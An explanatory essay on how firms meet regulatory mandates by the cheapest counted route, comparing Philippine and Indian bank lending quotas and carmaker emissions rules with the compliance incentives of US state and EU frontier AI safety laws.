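# How firms meet mandates by the cheapest route that counts: bank lending quotas and AI safety rules

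## What lending quotas and AI safety laws require

Directed credit rules make banks lend a set share of their funds to chosen sectors or borrowers, usually ones that banks would otherwise neglect. In the Philippines, *Republic Act No. 10000* (2010) required every bank, state-owned or private, to set aside at least 25% of its loanable funds for farming and fisheries. At least 10% of loanable funds had to go to agrarian reform beneficiaries, meaning farmers who received land under state redistribution programmes and landless farmworkers who gained from them. The other 15% was for agriculture in general.

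Over the following decade many banks paid fines instead. At the end of 2020 banks had P7.136 trillion in loanable funds. Their qualifying farm loans came to P642 billion, or 9% against the required 15%, and their agrarian reform loans to P71 billion, or 1% against the required 10%. Penalties had averaged around P2 billion a year since 2011, according to a central bank official cited in BusinessWorld's *Banks pay P2B yearly for failure to meet agri-agra quotas, BSP says*. Bruce Tolentino, a member of the central bank's Monetary Board, said in The Philippine Star's *Banks pay P6 B penalties for failure to meet agri-agra thresholds* (2018) that many banks would rather pay penalties than lend to farmers, because farmers are poor credit risks. Benjamin Diokno, the central bank's governor at the time of the 2020 figures, also blamed a lack of bankable farm projects and a short supply of eligible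 securities, so some of the shortfall may not have been the banks' choice.

The *intended activity* is what a rule was written to bring about, in this case new loans to farmers. The *shortfall* is the gap between the required amount and the amount that counts as compliance, here about P1.07 trillion at the end of 2020. *Substitute compliance* means meeting the letter of a rule by an action cheaper than the one it was meant to produce. (Financial regulators use the similar phrase "substituted compliance" to mean accepting another country's rules in place of their own.) Paying a fine is a borderline case, because the bank is still in breach, though the commercial reasoning may be the same.

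The law often accepts actions other than the intended one, which are called *alternative compliance*. Under the 2010 Philippine law, for example, a bank could buy bonds from two state banks, which then had to lend the proceeds to the farm sector. Whether such a purchase is also substitute compliance depends on what it costs the bank and what happens to the money afterwards. *Relabelling* means classifying existing or unrelated activity so that it counts towards a duty or falls outside one. For example, a bank that has always lent to a rice trader might now classify those loans as agricultural.

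*Additionality* is the part of the counted activity that would not have happened without the rule. It is the hardest of these quantities to observe. The Philippine banks' P713.6 billion in qualifying credit presumably includes many loans they would have made anyway, and a compliance ratio does not distinguish these from the rest.

AI developers have also come under legal duties since 2025. A *safety mandate* is a legal duty on an AI developer to assess, test, report, audit or limit risk, and it is meant to lower the risk from AI models. California's legislators distinguished the duty from the aim in the findings that open their 2025 law. They wrote that they wanted the act to create more transparency, but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

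### Credit rules in three countries

The Philippine quota applied only to funds that a bank generated after the 2010 law took effect that April. Besides direct loans to farmers, fisherfolk and their cooperatives, the law listed six ways to comply, including the state-bank bonds and loans for public works such as farm-to-market roads.

Congress replaced that law with *Republic Act No. 11901* (2022). A single 25% quota replaced the two separate ones, and banks new to the country are exempt for their first five years of operation. The list of other ways to comply grew to ten, including "sustainable finance" and loans to agricultural supply chains, and the central bank may add more. Eligible activities now include farm tourism and rural infrastructure such as highways, hospitals and public schools. Loans that generally benefit agrarian reform beneficiaries, or other groups that a government council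 names as priorities, count at ten times their outstanding amount unless the council sets a different weight. In the law's first year, banks still calculated the quota on loanable funds from April 2010, but after that they count only funds generated from the law's second year onwards. The 25% quota and the grace period for new banks were still in force in August 2026, when the Inquirer reported qualifying finance at more than three times the required amount.

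India sets a larger target and divides it more finely. Under directions that the Reserve Bank of India (2025) last updated on 11 September 2026, domestic commercial banks, and foreign banks with at least 20 branches, must direct 40% of their credit to "priority sectors". There are eight of these:

- agriculture
- micro, small and medium enterprises
- export credit
- education
- housing
- social infrastructure
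- renewable energy
- a residual group that includes microfinance loans and loans to start-ups

The percentage applies to adjusted net bank credit, which is roughly a bank's lending within India after prescribed additions and deductions. If the credit equivalent of the bank's off-balance-sheet commitments is larger, the percentage applies to that instead. Either way, the bank uses the amount from the same date a year earlier, so it knows its target in advance.

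The 40% target includes several sub-targets. For every ₹100 of the base, ₹18 must go to agriculture. Of that, ₹14 must go to farmers who are not companies, and ₹10 of the ₹14 must go to small and marginal farmers, who generally hold no more than two hectares. Micro enterprises must get ₹7.50. A ₹12 sub-target for "weaker sections" overlaps with these because a loan to a small farmer counts towards both, so a bank that meets its small-farmer sub-target already has ₹10 of the ₹12. Agriculture and micro enterprises together take up ₹25.50. The bank can lend the remaining ₹14.50 in any eligible category, provided that another ₹2 somewhere in the ₹40 goes to weaker sections.

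The required total is 75% for regional rural banks and 60% for small finance banks and urban co-operative banks. Foreign banks with fewer than 20 branches must meet a total of 40%, but they may use export credit for up to 32 percentage points of that.

The Reserve Bank measures each bank's position against its targets every quarter and takes a simple average of the quarters for the year. Each loan may count in only one of the eight categories. For most commercial banks, new priority lending counts at 125% of its value in districts where such credit is scarce and at 90% where it is plentiful. Banks that miss a target must place money in designated development funds that pay interest below the Reserve Bank's benchmark rate. The Reserve Bank also takes the miss into account when they apply for regulatory approvals.

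The United States rates banks instead of setting a lending quota. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, federal regulators examine how well each insured bank meets the credit needs of the whole community where it operates, including low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods, in a way consistent with sound banking. They publish one of four ratings: outstanding, satisfactory, needs to improve, or substantial noncompliance. A bank's record matters most when it applies to open a branch or merge with another bank, because the agencies must then consider it. For large banks, the examination under the 1995 rules covers lending, investments and services, and examiners judge performance against local conditions rather than a fixed national percentage. The agencies rewrote those rules in 2023, but a federal court in Texas blocked the new version in March 2024, and in July 2025 the agencies proposed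 to rescind it and return to the 1995 approach.

### AI safety laws and a voluntary accord

California, New York and Illinois have adopted closely related laws on "frontier" AI, the most powerful general-purpose models. California's Senate Bill 53 came first, and most of the definitions come from its full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A developer with such a model has some basic duties. If it and its affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has many more.

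The statute addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Harm from information that was already public in much the same form does not count.

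The central duty is to publish, implement and comply with a *frontier AI framework*, which is a developer's plan for identifying and managing catastrophic risks from its models. California requires the plan to address ten subjects. They include the capability thresholds at which the developer would regard a model as potentially catastrophic, the mitigations it would then apply, its protection of unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters), and its handling of risks from models used only internally. The developer chooses the thresholds. It must review the plan at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

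An *evaluation* is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, used as evidence about risk. A *third-party audit* is an outside body's examination of a firm's compliance, regardless of who selects and pays that body. A large developer in California must summarise its risk assessments in a transparency report when it releases a model, and must disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part. It does not have to commission an audit.

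The table sets out the main duties and dates as they stand in December 2026.

| Instrument | Applies to | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | All: publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers: publish and follow a frontier AI framework; send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use, by default every three months | 1 January 2026 for most provisions |
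| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same compute and revenue thresholds | Publish and follow a framework; publish transparency reports; file disclosures with the state; report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same compute and revenue thresholds | Broadly as in New York, plus an annual third-party audit and an anonymous internal channel for staff concerns | 1 January 2027 for disclosure statements and whistleblower rules; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
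| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of such models; the Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations | Evaluate models, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep models secure | 2 August 2025; enforcement by the Commission from 2 August 2026; 2 August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025 |
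| White House accord (voluntary) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | First: form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. Then: put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a compliance review by an independent board committee | 31 December 2026 for the first group; 31 January 2027 for the second |

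California's start date comes from Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the RAISE Act, short for Responsible AI Safety and Education, in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). The law covers models that developers build, deploy or operate in New York.

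Summaries of the New York law differ. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists a requirement of more than $100 million in computing costs and a catastrophic-risk threshold of 100 people. The cost requirement was in the original bill. *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (MultiState, 2026) describes the final version as following California on which models it covers, and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical across the three states, with a threshold of 50 people. The table follows the amended text.

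Illinois's law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the newest of the three and the only one that requires large developers to retain an independent auditor.

All three states let a developer meet a federal standard instead of the state's if a state agency designates the federal standard as substantially equivalent. In California, this option covers incident reporting. Illinois adds the condition that the federal standard must require third-party audits at least as rigorous as the state's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

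The 2026 debate over the EU AI Act's timetable mainly concerned its separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its digital omnibus package, to postpone them to December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the kind of system. The duties on general-purpose models had already begun by then. Providers of these models can demonstrate compliance by relying on a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The Act's 10²⁵ presumption is a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can also designate models below 10²⁵.

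No law compels the companies to keep the White House accord, so it is not a safety mandate in the sense used here. President Trump and the technology executives announced it on 29 September 2026. The accord includes independent audits and protections against unintended system access, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). It originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to the December and January deadlines at a later meeting with the administration's AI task force. The White House published them on 3 December.

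## How a firm picks the cheapest way to comply

A bank under a lending quota usually has several ways to reach it. Suppose that it must reach a counted total Q. Each route i has a cost per unit cᵢ, a weight wᵢ that sets how much each unit counts, and a cap kᵢ on how many units the bank can use. If the bank uses xᵢ units of each route and still falls short by s, it pays a penalty f on every unit of the shortfall. Its problem is then:

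minimise Σ cᵢxᵢ + f·s

subject to Σ wᵢxᵢ + s ≥ Q, with 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ kᵢ and s ≥ 0

The bank ranks the routes by cᵢ/wᵢ, the cost of one *counted* unit. It uses the cheapest route up to its cap, then moves on to the next. It stops when it reaches Q, or when the penalty is cheaper than the next route. Any other order wastes money, because the bank could save by moving a counted unit from a more expensive route to a cheaper one that still had room.

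A hypothetical bank has a quota of 100 and pays a penalty of 3% on any shortfall. It can meet the quota in three ways, each counting one for one. It could plausibly relabel existing loans worth up to 20, at a cost of 1% of their value. Approved bonds cost 2% in lost yield and can fill up to 40 of the quota. New farm loans, the intended activity, lose 6% after interest and have no cap. The bank relabels 20, buys 40 in bonds and pays the penalty on the remaining 40, at a total cost of 0.2 + 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.2. It makes no new farm loans, but the regulator's figures show that it has met 60% of its quota.

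The table shows how the bank responds when one thing changes. The penalty is 3% except in the second row.

| Change | Relabelled loans | Bonds | New farm loans | Shortfall | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 2.2 |
| Penalty rises to 7% | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Regulator stops all relabelling | 0 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 2.6 |
| Farm loans count four times | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 1.4 |
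| Farm loans count ten times | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Farm loans bring in other business worth 4.5% | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 1.4 |

A penalty of 5% would cost the bank more but change nothing else. Lending starts only once the penalty passes 6%, and even then it stops at 40, because relabelling and bonds are still cheaper. Lending jumps suddenly because the example assumes that every farm loan costs the same. A real bank would find some farmers safer than others and would respond more gradually. Stopping the relabelling would not increase lending to farmers, because the bank would pay the penalty on another 20 as its next cheapest option.

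A larger weight on farm loans can reduce farm lending. When farm loans count ten times, a counted unit costs 0.6%, less than relabelling, so the bank drops every other route. But it then needs to lend only 10 to meet the whole quota, half of what it would lend under a fourfold weight. The Philippine law of 2022 includes a tenfold weight, so this case matters in practice.

### Evidence from carmakers

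Carmakers have behaved much as the model predicts. *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* (Reynaert 2020) studies a European Union rule that limited the average carbon dioxide emissions of each maker's new cars to 130 grams per kilometre, adjusted for weight. Makers could change prices to sell more of their cleaner cars, build smaller cars, improve the technology, or get better results in the official laboratory test without cutting emissions on the road.

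A maker whose fleet stayed at the 2007 average of 146 grams would have owed a penalty of €1,280 per car, when the average car sold for €22,250. The penalty was high enough that every firm met the target by 2014, but the weak test let them do much of this only in the laboratory. Reynaert compared the official ratings with estimates of fuel use on the road and found that about 70% of the apparent speed-up in technology came from gaming the test. He estimates that the rule cut actual emissions by 5%, against a target of 18%. He concludes that better enforcement would have made cars more expensive, but that the extra reduction in emissions and other harms would have outweighed that cost.

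American fuel-economy rules gave generous weight to cars that could run on either petrol or ethanol, crediting them with far better mileage than they achieved. A carmaker that uses both this loophole and real improvements will use each until the last counted mile per gallon costs the same either way. The cost of the loophole is observable, so Anderson and Sallee (2011), in *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation*, used it to estimate the cost of real improvements. Their estimate was only $9 to $27 per vehicle for each extra mile per gallon.

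A firm's use of a loophole does not prove that the intended activity is expensive. The activity may cost only slightly more than the loophole, or the same at the margin. But the loophole's cost is evidence of the activity's cost only if the firm could still use the loophole more. The hypothetical bank has already relabelled as much as it can, so we can't infer the 6% cost of a farm loan from the 1% it pays for relabelling.

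### Detection, reputation and the firm's own gain

A false label costs little to apply, but an examiner may find it. Becker set out the usual economic treatment of such choices in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968 and reprinted as Becker (1974). In it, a person commits an offence if doing so offers more expected utility than spending the same time and resources on something else. For a firm that cares only about expected cost, a dishonest route costs c + p(F + L), where c is the cost of carrying it out, p the chance of detection and punishment, F the fine and L the loss of reputation.

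Suppose a detected relabelling costs the bank 15% of the loan in fines and lost reputation. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected cost of relabelling is 1% + 1.5% = 2.5%. This is less than the 3% penalty for an open shortfall, so the bank keeps relabelling. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected cost rises to 4%, and the bank stops relabelling.

The same condition can describe a firm that chooses between obeying a rule and ignoring it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example based on Indian data-protection fines. Compliance costs ₹100 million a year, the maximum fine is ₹2.5 billion, and the loss of reputation costs ₹1 billion. If the chance that a breach occurs and is punished is 15%, disobedience costs ₹525 million on average, over five times the cost of compliance. Compliance is cheaper whenever that chance is above about 3%. The numbers are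 illustrative, but they support the book's point that when fines are already large, their exact size matters less than the regulator's ability to detect breaches. When fines are small, their size can matter more, because breaking the rule may be cheaper even for a firm that is certain to be caught.

A firm may also gain from the intended activity. In the last row of the table, farm borrowers bring the bank other business worth 4.5% of their loans, so lending to them has a net cost of only 1.5%, and the bank lends 80. The fourfold weight gives the same cost per counted unit, but the bank then lends only 20, because each unit lent counts as four. If the other business were worth more than 6%, the bank would lend without any rule, and those loans would count toward the quota without being additional.

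AI developers have some incentive to make their products safe even without a mandate. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in chatbots. A chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice about cancellations harms the agency's reputation, so agencies will pay for a safer model or train it further themselves. Competition generally leads these businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The developer may invest too little because it does not collect the full value of its safety work.

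Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors but not catastrophic risks. A firm presumably gains less from reducing those risks, since so much of the loss would fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

Sometimes the cheapest route is to leave the work to another firm. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), one company builds a general model and specialists adapt it to particular uses. A weak safety minimum that applies only to the specialists can make the final product less safe than having no rule. The general developer knows the specialists must reach the minimum anyway, so it cuts its own effort. In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a minimum for either the developer or the specialists raises safety investment. He attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and its lack of competition and bargaining among the specialists. Both results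 are theoretical, so they cannot settle how often the effect occurs in practice.

### Effort moves to the measured task

The bank's routes to compliance compete for money, and tasks inside a firm also compete for people's time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines this second kind of competition. Its standard example is a school that pays teachers according to pupils' test scores. Teachers may work harder, but they may also spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and written expression, which the tests do not measure.

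Let B₁ be the value of a little more of the measured task and B₂ the value of a little more of the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when nothing about the second task is observable, the best reward for the first depends on

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

where the fraction comes from the teacher's costs of effort. It gives the amount of unmeasured work that the teacher drops for each extra unit of measured work. If an extra hour of test practice is worth 3 to the pupils but displaces half an hour of other teaching worth 8 an hour, the result is 3 − 4 = −1, and the school should not reward test scores. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, the fraction is negative and the case for the reward gets stronger.

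They prove a starker result for a building contractor. A homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. The contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and does not mind how it is split between speed and detail. With any bonus for speed, the contractor puts all the effort into speed. The best contract therefore pays a fixed sum with no bonus for speed, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

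A regulator cannot offer a fixed wage as an employer can, but Holmstrom and Milgrom describe two other tools. An employer can restrict the activities that compete with the hard-to-measure task, or give the easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A cap on the bonds a bank can count toward a lending quota resembles the first tool, because it limits the easy alternative to farm lending without trying to measure the quality of that lending.

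A reporting duty can draw effort away from AI safety or add to it. If the researchers who write a company's reports would otherwise be studying its models, the two tasks compete. But if a required test shows engineers where a model is dangerous, the tasks help each other, and requiring the test also leads to some of the safety work that is harder to measure. Whether a duty helps or hurts safety could easily differ between companies, or between two duties in the same law.

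Visible compliance can outrun real safety work even if neither task takes anything from the other. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model an AI vendor that chooses how open its product is to inspection and, at a separate cost, how much to reduce the harm it may do. Customers require a minimum of openness. The vendor meets the minimum and stops, because more openness costs money and makes it easier to prove harm. The vendor then sets its mitigation e according to expected enforcement:

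e = (λF/kₑ) × (H + Δ)

Here λF is the scale of penalties, and kₑ reflects how quickly mitigation becomes expensive. H is the vendor's exposure through its own openness and its customers' monitoring, and Δ is its exposure through independent audits. Burnat and Davidson call the outcome "proxy compliance" when the vendor meets the visible minimum but mitigates less than is best for society.

In the worked example, harm has a 60% probability without any mitigation. When customers are locked in and nobody audits independently, the vendor reduces it to 37%. Making it easier for customers to switch lowers it to 27%, since a customer who can leave has more reason to monitor. Adding strong independent audits brings it to zero. The audits account for most of the further reduction. On the model's scale, an audit exposure of about 0.42 would eliminate the harm however locked in the customers were, and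 the example uses 1. These values are invented, like those in the bank example. Contrary to the worry about teachers, a higher minimum of openness raises mitigation in this model, because it makes harm easier to prove and takes nothing from the safety budget.

### When a cheaper route does no harm

Firms look for cheaper ways to do things all the time, and regulators often want them to. A cheaper way to comply is harmful only if it fails to produce something the rule was meant to produce.

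Let vᵢ be the additional public benefit from one unit of route i. Switching from the intended activity to a cheaper route is harmless if the cheaper route has at least as high a value of vᵢ/wᵢ, the additional benefit per counted unit. Relabelling fails this test because it has no additional benefit, so its v is zero. Whether bonds pass depends on how the state bank that issues them uses the money. If it lends all of it to farmers who would otherwise have gone without loans, 40 in bonds does as much good as 40 in direct loans and costs the invented bank 1.6 less. If half the money only replaces loans that the state bank would have made anyway, half the benefit is lost.

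The saving also has to be real. A specialised farm lender may know its borrowers better and lose less on them, which saves money overall. But if the state bank takes the losses that the private bank avoided, taxpayers pay for them.

A route can fail this test and still be worth using. Suppose farm loans bring a public benefit worth 7 for every 100 lent, and bonds deliver half of it. Each 100 put into bonds instead of loans then loses 3.5 in benefits but saves 4 in costs. Society gains 0.5 overall, although farmers are worse off. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the legislature wanted the largest total gain or credit for farmers in particular.

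California's AI law lets a developer publish its transparency report as part of a larger document, such as the "system card" that AI companies already issue with new models. Readers still get the same information, and the company avoids writing it twice. A developer would also save money if it raised its own danger threshold so that a new model no longer needed safeguards, but the risk would remain unless the old threshold had been too cautious.

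### Cost, weight, cap and penalty in an AI safety law

The terms of the bank's problem have rough counterparts in California's law.

| Term | Lending quota | California's AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Required total, Q | A share of loans or funds | A list of separate duties |
| Cost, c | Lost yield, bad debts, administration | Staff, computing for tests, delayed releases, safeguards that make a model less useful |
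| Weight, w | How much each loan or bond counts | Whether a document or action satisfies the wording of a duty |
| Cap, k | Maximum use of bonds or other alternatives | Limits on redactions and other exceptions |
| Penalty, f | Charge on the shortfall | Fine for a violation, if the state detects and proves it |

The biggest difference is in Q. A bank's farm loans and bonds count toward one total, so extra bonds can make up for missing loans. An AI developer must meet each duty separately, and a longer safety plan does not make up for a missing incident report, so it looks for the cheapest action that satisfies each duty.

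The weights are also cruder, because an action generally either satisfies a duty or does not, so doing it especially well earns little legal credit. The statute sets no minimum number of tests or hours for a risk assessment, so a thin one can count as much as a thorough one if the developer's own framework requires no more. More precise metrics would not always solve this. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) argues that some metrics cannot be enforced perfectly even in principle. For example, providers can use randomisation to game a minimum accuracy requirement for whichever group of users a model serves worst.

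The limit on redactions is the clearest example of a cap. A developer may remove material from its published documents only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. These conditions limit how much of a report a developer can remove, though "necessary" is more open to argument than a cap of 40 on bonds.

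California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the Illinois maximum as $3 million for repeat violations. In both states, only the attorney general can bring a case. Suppose a duty costs $5 million to carry out properly, and neglecting it is a single violation with a 10% chance of punishment. The maximum California fine adds only $100,000 to the expected cost of neglect. A company considering only cost would comply only if punishment also meant losing more than $49 million in business, reputation or political goodwill. Losses that large are quite possible for the largest developers, but the deterrent would then come almost entirely from customers, investors and politicians.

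## Paying the penalty instead of complying

Under the 2010 Philippine law, a bank that missed its lending quotas owed an annual penalty of 0.5% of the shortfall. The central bank, Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas, made this a quarterly charge in *BSP Circular No. 736* (2011). At the end of each quarter, a bank added its shortfalls on the 10% agrarian reform quota and the 15% farm quota and paid 0.125% of the total. Extra agrarian reform loans could offset a shortfall in farm lending, but not the reverse.

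The last column of the table applies the annual rate of 0.5% to the whole banking system's shortfall. The 2018 and 2019 figures come from *Compliance of the Banking Sector to Agri-Agra Law (RA 10000)* and the later ones from *Banks' Compliance with the Agri-Agra Law (RA 10000)*, both by the Agricultural Credit Policy Council, a government body.

| End of year | Loanable funds (P billion) | Required, 25% | Counted | Shortfall | Implied annual fine |
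|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4,963.3 | 1,240.8 | 707.4 | 533.4 | 2.7 |
| 2019 | 6,173.6 | 1,543.4 | 733.9 | 809.5 | 4.0 |
| 2020 | 7,136.5 | 1,784.1 | 713.6 | 1,070.5 | 5.4 |
| 2021 | 7,992.5 | 1,998.1 | 851.8 | 1,146.4 | 5.7 |

About 60% of the 2020 fine came from the agrarian reform quota, although it was the smaller of the two quotas. These figures are estimates of what banks owed. The shortfall grew during 2020, so four quarterly charges would have come to less than P5.4 billion. But the estimates use system-wide totals, which could understate the fine by letting one bank's surplus cancel another's gap. The central bank allowed this only within a banking group.

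The average of P2 billion a year that BusinessWorld reported looks low beside these numbers because the quota covered only funds generated since April 2010, so banks had little to pay in 2011, and the base then grew every year. A central bank official told senators that the central bank had collected P13.4 billion from 2011 to 2018 (Dela Cerna, 2021, *Agri-agra law violation fines surge to P13B*). If the shortfall grew steadily between the year-end figures, banks owed about P3.4 billion more for 2019 and P4.7 billion for 2020, which brings the ten-year total to P21.5 billion, or just over P2 billion a year.

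The Philippine Star's *Anti-money laundering among top concerns of Philippines banks* (2021) gives a total of P10.3 billion in fines for the decade, and *Opening Statement of Sen. Cynthia Villar* (Villar, 2021) gives the same figure as the total at the end of 2020. This is inconsistent with the central bank having already collected more than that by 2018. The figure may be an old running total, since subtracting the 2018 fine, which was probably around P2.5 billion, from the P13.4 billion leaves about P10.9 billion.

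### What the banks saved by paying

A fine of 0.5% makes a farm loan worthwhile only if the loan's return, after bad debts and running costs, is no more than half a percentage point below that of the bank's next best use of the money. On a loan of P50,000, the bank avoids a fine of P250 a year, which would hardly pay for a loan officer to visit a remote farm.

Losses on bad debts alone could equal most of the half point. In September 2018, 2.78% of farm loans were non-performing, against about 1.85% of all bank loans, as Cuaresma and Arcalas reported in the BusinessMirror. If banks eventually lost half the value of their non-performing loans, farm loans would have cost them an extra 0.46% of their value compared with bank loans overall, though over more than one year. The non-performing share of farm loans had reached 7.3% by 2021, according to Manila Bulletin's *Banks released higher agri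 loans BSP survey*.

These figures also describe the farmers banks had chosen to lend to. To reach 25%, banks would have had to add farmers who were presumably riskier, or at least smaller and further away. In a 2022 survey reported by Manila Bulletin, big banks charged 4.6% to 7.2% on farm loans, while thrift banks and small banks outside the capital charged 13% to 20%. Part of that difference probably reflects the cost of serving small borrowers. *Agriculture credit*, an opinion column in the Philippine Daily Inquirer, describes farmers with one hectare whose cash flow does not cover enough food.

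Branches reported an average repayment rate of only 68% in the Agricultural Credit Policy Council's *The 2021 Countryside Bank Survey*. That was a pandemic year, and some late borrowers presumably paid eventually, so the banks may not have lost all of the other 32%.

Rural and cooperative banks, which mainly serve farmers and fishermen, faced the same 0.5% penalty and comfortably exceeded the combined quota. At the end of 2019, they had 32.5% of their loanable funds in qualifying credit, compared with 11.8% for the large banks and 7.7% for the mid-sized thrift banks. This is what one would expect if the penalty was too small to change banks' behavior and each type of bank lent as much as suited it.

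Banks may also have been unable to meet the quota. Farming made up 9% of the economy in 2018, but the law reserved 25% of loanable funds for it. A central bank official told Cuaresma and Arcalas that lending to the sector had grown from P232.7 billion in March 2012 to P598.3 billion in September 2018, but that banks' funds had grown much faster than farmers' capacity to borrow. Banks complained to the agriculture secretary that they were paying fines while the government offered them no farm programmes to finance. To the extent that they were right, a higher fine would have raised revenue without increasing lending much.

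The central bank kept 10% of the penalties to cover its costs and split the rest equally between the state crop insurer and a fund that guaranteed loans to small farmers. On the 2020 estimate, P4.8 billion a year would have gone to reducing the risks that kept banks from lending to farmers. Tolentino, the Monetary Board member who said that banks preferred to pay, told The Philippine Star that the law "essentially acts like a tax on the banks".

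Senator Imee Marcos's bill, *An Act Consolidating the Loan Allocation Provided for Agriculture and Fisheries Credit* (2023), would have raised the charge to 2% and made the officials responsible for a shortfall personally liable. At 2%, the 2020 shortfall would have cost banks P21.4 billion a year, and a P50,000 loan would have saved its lender P1,000 in penalties. The central bank's rules under the 2022 law had kept the charge at 0.5%, according to Manila Bulletin's *BSP sets rules on banks mandatory agri financing* (2022), so the Philippines has not tested the higher rate.

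### Prices and sanctions

Marcos and Tolentino disagreed about what kind of payment this was. Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) gives the standard account of the difference between a price and a sanction. A price is what someone pays to do something permitted, such as parking at a meter. A sanction is a loss the state imposes for doing something forbidden, such as parking in front of a fire station.

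With a price, a person's cost rises smoothly as they do more of an activity, while with a sanction it jumps at the point where the activity becomes illegal. People therefore adjust to small changes in a price, but a small change in a sanction often makes no difference because the jump is already large enough to keep most of them within the law. They respond much more to a change in the legal limit.

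The Philippine charge was half a centavo a year for each peso by which a bank missed its quota, with no fixed penalty on top. Marcos wrote that banks had a duty to obey the law "with utmost good faith", but the charge that Congress chose worked like a price. India's low-interest deposits work the same way, since the bank's loss grows in proportion to its shortfall.

The same central bank rules did sanction wilful misreporting, with daily fines and administrative penalties for the bank and possible criminal charges for its officers. Reporting a shortfall was therefore much safer than mislabelling loans to hide it, which may help explain why so many banks reported large shortfalls year after year.

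Cooter argues that officials should set prices when they can measure the harm an activity does, and use sanctions when they know how people ought to behave but can't measure the harm. Prices also have an advantage when the cost of complying varies a lot between firms, according to a summary of his article on the reference website Living Economics. Farm lending fits this quite well, since rural banks could lend and city banks could pay. But the 0.5% penalty had no evident connection to the value of a farm loan that a bank did not make.

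Neither prices nor sanctions fit AI safety well. Setting a price is hard because nobody can say precisely how much expected harm a thin risk assessment adds. A sanction works best with a clear line, but legislators are also unsure what a good assessment looks like and have left much of the standard to the developers. A rule that requires developers to follow their own plans is only as clear as those plans.

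### The day-care fine

A small fine can even increase the behaviour it penalises. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals, then they introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres and kept the other four as a control group. Parents at those six centres paid 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, while a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks.

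The six centres averaged 8.0 late arrivals per centre per week before the fine, 16.4 during it, and 18.7 in the four weeks after it ended. The control centres averaged 10.0, 9.2 and 8.3 over the same periods.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine gave parents information. The contract had not specified what would happen to parents who were often late, so they had some reason to fear something worse than a fine, such as losing their place. Once the centre posted a fine of 10 shekels, they could conclude that this was the worst it would do. Removing the fine did not restore that uncertainty. Another explanation is that parents had felt guilty about imposing on the teacher, and stopped feeling guilty once they could pay.

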